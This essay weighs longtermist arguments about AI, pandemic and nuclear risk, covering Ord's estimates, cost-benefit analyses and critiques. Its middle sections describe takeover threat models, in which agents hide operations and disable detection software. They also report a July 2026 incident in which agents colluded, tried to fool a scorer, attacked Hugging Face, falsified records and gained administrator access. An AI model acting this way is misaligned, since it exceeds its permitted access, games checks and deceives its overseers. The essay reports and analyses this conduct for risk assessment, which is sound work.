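On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their statement, which repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits and requires no inspections. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks,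 and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals. China's agreement to take part is still a small advance on the treaties between Washington and Moscow. The three governments could use the dialogue to discuss alert levels and human control of launches, which would not require China to cap its arsenal.

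## Why do longtermists give so much weight to AI?

Ord estimates that an existential catastrophe from AI is a hundred times as likely as one from nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and no AI system has done anything comparable, so the case for worrying about AI depends on what future systems might do. Some of the dangers longtermists have in mind would kill people, while others could leave everyone alive in a permanently worse world.

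### How could AI shape the far future?

Ord thinks the most plausible danger is that an AI system seizes control in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Developers reward a system for good results in training rather than writing its goals line by line, and it may learn to pursue something slightly different, such as a high score instead of the work the score is supposed to measure. Almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to stop people from switching it off and to acquire money, computers and influence.

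A takeover could begin inside an AI company. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, might set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and disable the software meant to detect it. If the company then let those agents do more of its research, they could influence the design of later models. Ord warns in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) that a model secretly working against its developers could pass its goals on to its successor. A single failure might then affect a series of increasingly powerful systems, which is one reason to expect the harm to last.

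People could also lose control slowly. Companies, courts and armies might let AI systems make more and more decisions because the systems are faster and cheaper, until nobody could run these institutions without them. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that humans might survive under a superintelligent AI system much as giant pandas survive under us. We have chosen to conserve them, but they have no influence over what we do.

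AI systems that obey their owners perfectly could still be dangerous if they have very few owners. When progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind its rival stays about a year behind. But if AI systems take over much of AI research, Ord thinks the first company to reach that point could gain a lead worth many years. A government with such a lead might be able to replace its soldiers and police with AI, and its hold on power could become permanent gradually. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a dictator who is secure for only ten years, uses that time to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, and gains AGI before the twenty years are over.

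Even without a dictator, the world could get stuck with the values that happen to be common when advanced AI arrives. If a government had been able to make its laws permanent in 1750, slavery might still be legal there. AGI could permanently enforce today's laws, including any that later generations would have come to regard as terrible. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that growing wealth might not correct such mistakes. As people get richer, extra luxuries mean less to them and they may spend more on moral causes, but those causes can be misguided too. Very rich people might, for example, fill other planets with temples to their god. 80,000 Hours is less confident that people can prevent this kind of lock-in than that they can reduce the risk of extinction.

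Criminals, terrorists or governments could also misuse AI, for example to attack computer networks or develop pathogens. Most such attacks would do no permanent damage. Engineers could repair a power grid after a cyberattack, for instance. Misuse matters for the far future mainly when it leads to permanent harm, such as extinction or a tyranny that nobody can remove.

The last danger is harm to AI systems themselves. Some of them may one day feel pleasure or pain, and 80,000 Hours thinks their lives would then matter morally. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the first laws on digital beings among the decisions that might have permanent effects. If companies have already built their businesses on owning such beings, they will have a strong reason to oppose giving them rights, as the meat industry does with farm animals. Governments could also make the opposite mistake and give rights to systems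 that feel nothing. If such a system could vote and make a million copies of itself, it might take political power away from people without benefiting anyone.

### How did Ord reach 10%?

In 2020, Ord gave a 50% chance that AI systems able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive within a century, and a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe if they did. Multiplied together, these give a 10% risk. He broke down the nuclear risk in the same way in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, multiplying a 5% chance of full-scale war by a 2% chance that humanity would never recover, which gives 0.1%. His estimate for AI is a hundred times higher because he thought such systems were ten times as likely to arrive as a full-scale nuclear war was to happen, and ten times as likely to cause permanent ruin if they arrived.

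Ord took the 50% from the general view among AI experts at the time. The 20% was his own judgement, and he accepted that the arguments behind it were far from conclusive. He said that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the risk from AI between about 3% and 30%.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly narrow. The true risk could be a hundred times lower than 10%, though not a hundred times higher. It is also unclear which dangers the 10% covers. Ord wrote mostly about an AI system seizing control and mentioned misuse and a slow loss of control as "other threats". If he left those out of the 10%, his total for AI should be higher.

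He did not think his argument for action depended on the exact figure. He wrote that someone who put the risk at 1% should still treat it as a major global priority. That is right if people can reduce the risk, but it leaves open how much they should spend on doing so.

The estimate was also made with a different kind of AI in mind. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written nearly four years after the book, Ord recalls that the leading systems at the time of the book were agents that learned to win games. They had no information about human values, and it was hard to see how anyone could teach them. Language models have learned from around a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another. Giving a system enough information about ethics is therefore no longer a worry, but developers still have to get the system to be guided by it. Ord adds that language models are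 not agents by nature, so a company might first build a safe system that only answers questions, and use it to help control more dangerous ones. But he also notes that the race to build AI, once between a few laboratories, is now between the largest companies in the world.

Companies now routinely turn language models into agents, despite earlier hopes that the models would stay passive. Ord expected people to manage this, but he could not know how soon.

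Ord's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have also changed. In July 2026 he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he meant AI able to take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred. If he considers dates before and after that range equally likely, he puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within a century at nearly 90%. Multiplying that by his old figure of 20% gives an existential risk of nearly 18%. This is not Ord's own estimate, because he may no longer believe the 20% and the two milestones differ slightly. But it shows that a change in the expected date can nearly double the estimated risk, even if nobody learns anything new about how dangerous the technology is.

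### What happened in July 2026?

The best evidence that AI agents can escape their developers' control comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study AI risks, investigated the attack on OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

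OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data. By accident, about a third of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

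Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the hidden data for any of the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade.

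The agents also cooperated in ways that would matter in a more serious case. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though all those the investigators found were small tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI discovered this only after 19 July, when a separate group of agents gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters and set off an alarm.

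Wijk and colleagues had good access, but they could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read, so they used another OpenAI model to analyse it. Its analysis contained mistakes and tended to follow the agents' own view of events, so the number of messages is more reliable than the explanation of why the agents sent them.

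Other organisations have reported similar problems. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies, and blamed the incidents on an outside evaluator's faulty set-up. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic and the institute counted different things, so their figures don't give a general rate of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

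### Does this make extinction more likely?

None of these incidents did major damage, but they make one part of the argument about loss of control much harder to dismiss. AI agents have now pursued the wrong goal, worked with others and hidden their actions, and their developer took days to notice. Before that, critics could say such behavior was only a thought experiment.

This incident was a long way from causing human extinction. The agents were pursuing a passing score, and nothing suggests that they were trying to harm people or gain lasting power. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had led to their behaviour. Most of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. To take over the world, AI systems would have to keep operating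 while governments and companies tried to stop them.

The less someone would expect such an incident if AI were safe, the more it should raise her estimate of the risk. Suppose she thinks it three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. An estimate of 10% should then rise to 25%, while the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction would rise to only about 1.1%. Someone who expected agents to misbehave like this in either world has no reason to change her estimate. The incident therefore can't settle the disagreement between people who began with very different estimates.

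It is also better to discover such faults while AI systems are too weak to do much harm. People learned to make cars safer after accidents that killed a few people at a time. Ord fears that people could fail to learn this way with AI if systems that improve other AI systems squeeze five years of progress into one. Society might then skip the moderate failures that would have led companies and governments to act.

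### What are people doing about it?

Some researchers work on alignment, and the July attack shows one reason this is hard. OpenAI had trained its agents to keep trying when a task was difficult. That is useful in most work, but it became a fault when the agents could only complete the task by cheating. Researchers have to teach a system both to persist and to recognise when it should give up.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so that people don't have to judge it by its behaviour alone. For now, many models also provide easier evidence by working through problems in ordinary language before they act. Wijk and colleagues could explain much of the attack only because they had about 1,300 transcripts of this reasoning. Ord thinks giving up readable reasoning for a more efficient model would be a terrible trade, and he hopes researchers will come to see it as morally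 wrong. He is probably right about the trade, but readable reasoning is not enough by itself if agents learn to falsify their records.

Before the public can use a model, evaluators test what it can do and how it behaves. Several of the 2026 incidents began in such tests, so evaluators now need much more secure places to run them. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Those researchers could run the models and study the training data, and so could find out how the July agents came to behave as they did.

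People who work on AI governance design laws, company rules and international agreements. Technical work alone would do little to stop a small group from using a perfectly obedient system to seize power, or to protect digital minds from their owners. Someone who worries mainly about those dangers therefore has more reason to work on governance.

### How soon could the danger come?

If Ord's median is right, there is an even chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2038, when most people alive today will still be living. He points out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, without counting anyone in later generations. 80,000 Hours believes that losing control of powerful AI systems could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

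Ord himself gives some of the best reasons to doubt that advanced AI will come so soon. Models keep mastering new tests, but nobody knows how many more abilities they would need to replace human workers. Companies have increased their computing power partly by spending more each year and by taking over chips that would have had other uses, and neither can continue indefinitely. New books and scientific papers add little to the text that models have already trained on.

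Recent progress has also been fastest where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a mathematical problem thousands of times and learn from each success. Ord says it might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn to run one in the same way. Even a superintelligent system might at first resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. Ord thinks it could need from six months to 20 years to gain the experience needed for senior jobs, depending on the work.

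These are strong reasons to doubt that AI will soon transform the whole economy. They apply less to hacking, because a computer can check immediately whether a break-in has worked. AI systems could therefore become dangerous hackers while still being poor at running a café. But to take permanent control of the world without human help, they would also have to run mines, power stations and chip factories, which is much more like running a café than like hacking.

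A careful forecaster's range for the arrival of advanced AI runs from three years to more than a century, so nobody can be confident about the date. Ord thinks governments should prepare for an early arrival and also start work that would take a decade to finish. Suppose a five-year project has a 50% chance of becoming useless because AI arrives first. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a one-year project, it still does five times as much in expectation.

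### Where have the money and careers gone?

Ord compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The importance of an existential risk is how many percentage points it adds to total existential risk. Tractability is how much progress extra work would make, and neglectedness is how little others are already doing. He multiplies the three to roughly estimate what extra work would achieve. AI risk scored highly for years because longtermists thought it was the largest risk and hardly anyone worked on it.

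80,000 Hours has ranked loss of control to AI systems as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In 2020 AI came first on its list of seven recommended areas, which also included pandemics, nuclear security and extreme climate change. After the July attack, it published advice on how to move into work on AI safety and linked to hundreds of vacancies. It says the field needs people with experience in security, policy and operations as well as in machine learning. Ord, who wrote a book about every kind of existential risk, has also moved into AI work and is now at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative.

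The problem is also better known than it was. In a YouGov poll of September 2026, half of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Wider concern could make further work on the problem more or less valuable. In 2020 Ord discussed the same question about climate change, which was then attracting huge protests. Public pressure can make it easier to pass a law, but one more protester adds very little when a million people are already marching.

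Greaves and MacAskill estimated in 2021 that a dollar spent on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets. If they are right, the field could grow a great deal before donors should look elsewhere. Suppose the whole field spent about $30 million a year at the time, and the value of the next dollar halves each time spending doubles. Spending would then have to reach about $120 billion a year before the next dollar would do as much good if spent on bednets. A result that large is a reason to doubt the estimate, but the estimate could be a hundred times too high and still justify spending over $1 billion a year.

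## Is longtermism needed to justify this work?

Preventing a catastrophe would also save people alive today. Whether that justifies the spending depends on what prevention costs and what else the money could buy. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter.

### The cost-benefit argument

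They apply cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

1. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, about 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one.
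2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it must be about 1.85% a decade, because 0.9815 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.83.
3. World population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed five billion people would kill at least five in every nine. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
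4. A ten-year programme of prevention would cost the United States less than $400 billion. The listed items come to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biosecurity and up to $10 billion each is for nuclear risk and AI.
5. The programme would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1.85% to 1.75%. Each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
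6. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at between about $7 million and $16.5 million in 2021. At the lowest figure, 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
7. Agencies discount benefits that arrive later. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years, and they apply a rate of 7% a year, the highest that agencies have to use. Dividing $1.27 trillion by 1.07¹⁰ gives $646 billion.

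The value of a statistical life is the amount that a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, they value a statistical life at $7 million. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

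The programme would cost each American about $1,200 and bring a benefit worth about $1,960. This calculation counts only American lives, and most of the benefit goes to people who already exist. About 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to Americans alive in 2025. Counting only those years, the total benefit is $517 billion, which is still more than the programme's total cost.

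### Which inputs are weakest?

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest input because nobody has measured it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about our own. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

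The next table repeats their calculation for other reductions. The last column uses a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, which are less cautious assumptions that they also consider.

| Cut in the decade's risk (percentage points) | American lives saved | Value on cautious assumptions | Value on less cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 907,500 | $3.2 trillion | $8.1 trillion |
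| 0.1 | 181,500 | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.05 | 90,750 | $323 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.01 | 18,150 | $65 billion | $161 billion |

To break even, the $400 billion programme must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points on the cautious assumptions and 0.025 on the others. If it cuts the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, its benefits are worth less than its cost on both sets of assumptions.

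The 17% does not enter the final multiplication, but it limits how much risk the programme can remove. On Ord's figures, the programme breaks even if it removes about 3% of the decade's risk. If the true risk were 2% a century, it would have to remove nearly a third of the decade's risk. Shulman and Thornley also accept that the danger from AI and pathogens may come mostly in later decades, which would put this decade's risk below 1.85%.

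The parts of the programme would need very different reductions in risk to pay for themselves. The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by less than 0.002 percentage points. The $300 billion for biosecurity would have to cut it by about 0.046 points, or 15% of the decade's risk from engineered pandemics on Ord's figures. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's deliberately cautious assumption that a similar sum removes just 1% of the risk, the biosecurity spending would fall far short.

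The biosecurity measures would also protect people from ordinary pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. If pandemics that bad come about once a century, the measures would have to prevent one in five. That seems achievable, and it makes the case for biosecurity much less speculative than the case for AI safety.

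### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Many longtermists hold that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that this premise "overshoots" because it supports spending more to prevent catastrophes but also imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk.

*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2022), an essay by a critic who still thinks existential risk is important, shows how extreme the costs could be. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, spending the entire US GDP to lower existential risk by half a trillionth of a percentage point would do as much good as donating the money to the best global health charities. With the smallest estimate, 10¹⁴ future people, the result is less absurd but still startling: a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would be well spent if it lowered the risk by 0.008 percentage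 points. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, that reduction is worth only about $50 billion.

A government that took the longtermist premise literally might pay researchers large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and train them to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Strict limits on new technology could also leave people without cures for their diseases. Voters would soon remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think imposing these policies on them would be wrong in any case.

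This shows that a democratic government can't use the longtermist premise to set its budget, but not that the premise is false, since voters can reject a true moral claim. A longtermist who believes that people also have special duties to those alive today can avoid the extreme conclusion, but then needs another way to decide how much is enough, such as cost-benefit analysis.

### What longtermism still adds

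Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. The best projects for protecting the far future, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save lives soon, so both policies would fund them. Later projects achieve less because earlier ones have already removed some of the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance lowers the overall risk to 0.5%. A monitoring network that then halves the second chance lowers it to 0.25%, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, but it would have achieved a reduction of 0.5 points if it had come first.

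This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't establish the "almost as much" claim. Shulman and Thornley assert, without estimating the difference, that projects that fail a cost-benefit test are much less effective at reducing existential risk. A policy that greatly delayed a dangerous technology might remove a lot of risk and still fail the test, because people alive today would lose the technology's benefits.

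Refuges are the clearest case in which longtermism changes the answer. These are large, well-supplied shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. They would save only a tiny share of the people now alive, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But if a few thousand survivors could restart civilisation, refuges might save almost the whole future.

Shulman and Thornley would justify government spending on refuges by counting what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more.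 In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77% when they were told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents didn't have to spend any money, so their answers don't show that they would pay.

They also want longtermists to promise not to push governments beyond this compromise, even in private. Without that promise, other citizens might reasonably fear that longtermists in office would sacrifice them for the future, and might shut longtermists out of politics altogether.

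The table compares how the two outlooks would rank different kinds of work.

| Work | If only living people count | If future people also count |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | High if the danger is near and the work is effective | High even if success is much less likely |
| Pandemic monitoring and vaccines | High, because they help in ordinary outbreaks | High, with more emphasis on the worst pathogens |
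| Preventing nuclear war | High, because a war could kill billions | Usually below AI, because survivors would probably rebuild |
| Refuges | Low, because few people would fit | High |
| Preventing permanent tyranny | Depends on the harm in the next few decades | High |

### Do present lives put these causes first?

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that campaigners should usually warn people about danger to themselves rather than to people in the distant future. He cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If she is right, AI could kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. People can consider whether this danger is real without first accepting a controversial theory about future generations.

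Alexander also doubts that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons often disagree about what to do. To make them disagree, he has to imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for living people, and only someone who counts future generations has a clear reason to prefer the second. He thinks real choices are rarely so close. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which effective charities could save for $30 million. He expects that spending the same amount on existential risk could reduce the chance of an apocalypse by much more than one in a million.

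The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees. "A Case Against Strong Longtermism" summarises his view that reducing existential risk isn't much more effective than the best global health work if future generations aren't counted, and that longtermism may therefore be needed to justify prioritising existential risk.

We can test this using Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about how much risk a given sum removes. The next table uses three sets of risk estimates to show how many lives each $100 would save, counting only the eight billion people alive today.

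| Risk estimates | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.008 | 0.0000015 | 0.025 |
| Superforecasters (extinction only) | 0.03 | 0.000004 | 0.025 |
| Ord | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.025 |

AI safety saves a third as many present lives as bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the risk, slightly more than bednets on the superforecasters' estimate, and 32 times as many on Ord's. Pandemic preparedness saves fewer than bednets in every row of the table. All these figures are somewhat too high for a donor who cares only about people alive today, because a catastrophe in 2090 would mostly kill people who haven't been born yet.

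Alexander's claim about $30 million therefore holds if Ord's estimate is roughly right, but not if Greaves and MacAskill's is. A longtermist would favour AI safety under all three estimates.

This fits with Shulman and Thornley's result, because governments and donors compare the same work with different alternatives. A programme that lowers the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation. If it costs $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life. This is a bargain for a government willing to pay $7 million per life, but it is 20 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. So a government can justify the programme without longtermism, but a donor who could give to anyone in the world often can't, unless she thinks the risk is high or finds a much cheaper project.

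In a reply to Alexander's essay, MacAskill argued that any agreement between the two outlooks is fragile. If the field gets more money, the cheapest ways to save present lives will run out first. People who joined only because they feared dying soon might leave if AI progress slowed. Others might decide that the personal benefits of advanced AI outweigh a small risk of death, and campaign to build it faster. Campaigning only about survival would also neglect the danger that safe AI makes bad values permanent. He wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on.

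It is also unclear whether fear of death motivates people better than longtermism does, even if Alexander has found a good reason for them to care about existential risk. MacAskill cited tests in which the educated public responded about equally well to messages about longtermism and existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in a preprint that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action on AI, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They find that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more.

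### How much would it be worth spending on AI risk?

Shulman and Thornley estimated the cost of a list of projects. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) instead calculates how much a society should spend in total if its members care only about their own lives. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

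In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction from AI, which they face at the end of a period of about ten years. They should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of a life (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

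That is a rough lower estimate, because effectiveness changes as spending grows. In the full model, Jones assumes that people could eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which by his formula would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

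Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the best share of GDP to spend averaged slightly more than 8%, but was zero in about a third of cases. Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year. Counting future generations would raise the total. According to *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment blog's summary of his results, the best share is 29.5% when people also value their descendants' lives.

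An average can be a poor guide because a government has to choose one budget before it knows which case it is in. The results also depend heavily on the size of the risk. Under Jones's other main assumptions, optimal spending in his model is zero if the risk is below about 0.24% over the ten years. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is only about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly up to 2100.

But the model may greatly understate how much the first dollars would reduce the risk. It implies that the first $1 billion would remove about 0.001% of the risk, whereas Greaves and MacAskill assumed 1%, nearly a thousand times as much. If early safety research is anywhere near as effective as they assumed, some spending is worthwhile even at the superforecasters' level of risk. Neither assumption has good evidence behind it. Jones makes a strong case that a selfish society should take a 1% risk of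 extinction very seriously, but his work can't show how many billions of dollars safety researchers could use well.

### Do distant dangers distract from present harms?

Some critics think the work does damage even if the calculations are right, because it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. For example, software can discriminate against job applicants, and people use AI to make fake pornography of women they know.

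In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and argue that this ambition has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They say that AI developers harm marginalised groups and centralise power while using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Instead of AGI, they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety. Many longtermists who fear AI would welcome that proposal. The history Gebru and Torres describe may be a reason to examine longtermists' motives, but it can't show how dangerous AGI would be.

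AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, criticises longtermist reasoning about AI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks. They object to multiplying small, speculative probabilities by huge future populations, because the result will outweigh any present harm and because human rights don't fit into such calculations. They also think longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, in which abuses of rights weaken democracy until governments can no longer deal with serious threats. Finally, they think it suits AI companies to discuss extinction, which doesn't threaten this year's profits, instead of harms for which regulators might fine them.

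The point about huge numbers is a good objection to strong longtermism, and resembles Shulman and Thornley's complaint that strong longtermism goes too far. It has less force against Shulman and Thornley's argument, which doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future. Loi and colleagues could still object that a cost-benefit analysis counts deaths and dollars but leaves out dignity and unfair treatment.

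*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

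Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent.

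| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential-risk headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12, not significant after adjustment |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36, not significant after adjustment |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42, just short of significance after adjustment |
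| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11, not significant |

The adjustment accounts for the effects that running many tests will turn up by chance. The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction in the table. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, whose result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. In that experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

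This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss discrimination or job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention in everyday life, because each participant was asked directly about immediate harms, and the question would bring those harms to mind even for someone who had just read about extinction. An editor with limited space on the front page might still drop a story about biased software to run one about extinction.

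*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless cites the experiments as proof that the charge of distraction is untrue. Hoes said more cautiously, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Money and political effort

Hoes and Gilardi tested for distraction by looking at what people believe about AI. Their results don't show where donors send their money or what legislators work on, both of which Loi and colleagues complain about.

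They point out that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to research on AI alignment. That takes funding from work on AI's present harms only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to it. Much of it might have gone to work on pandemics or global health, which Open Philanthropy also supports. Other donors have continued to fund work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to Gebru's research institute and $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants show that funding did not suddenly collapse, but they can't show how much the groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

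A trade-off is more likely within a fixed budget. If an AI company has 50 safety researchers and assigns 40 to loss of control, only 10 are left to study whether its chatbot manipulates lonely users. Loi and colleagues worry about this kind of neglect.

The evidence on political effort is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses, although the risk of extinction from AI had been in the news for months. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with problems such as bias.

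Loi and colleagues also describe how a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder gained access to an important office, but not that this access led Heinrich to neglect present harms. To test that, someone would have to compare the bills and hearings he worked on with those of similar senators who had no such adviser.

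Some laws would help with both kinds of danger. Independent auditors could check for discrimination and for signs that a model deceives its users, and companies could report both kinds of failure to the same regulator. But a regulator with ten AI specialists would still have to divide them between investigating hiring software and testing whether new models can escape human control.

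## When does longtermism favour slowing a technology?

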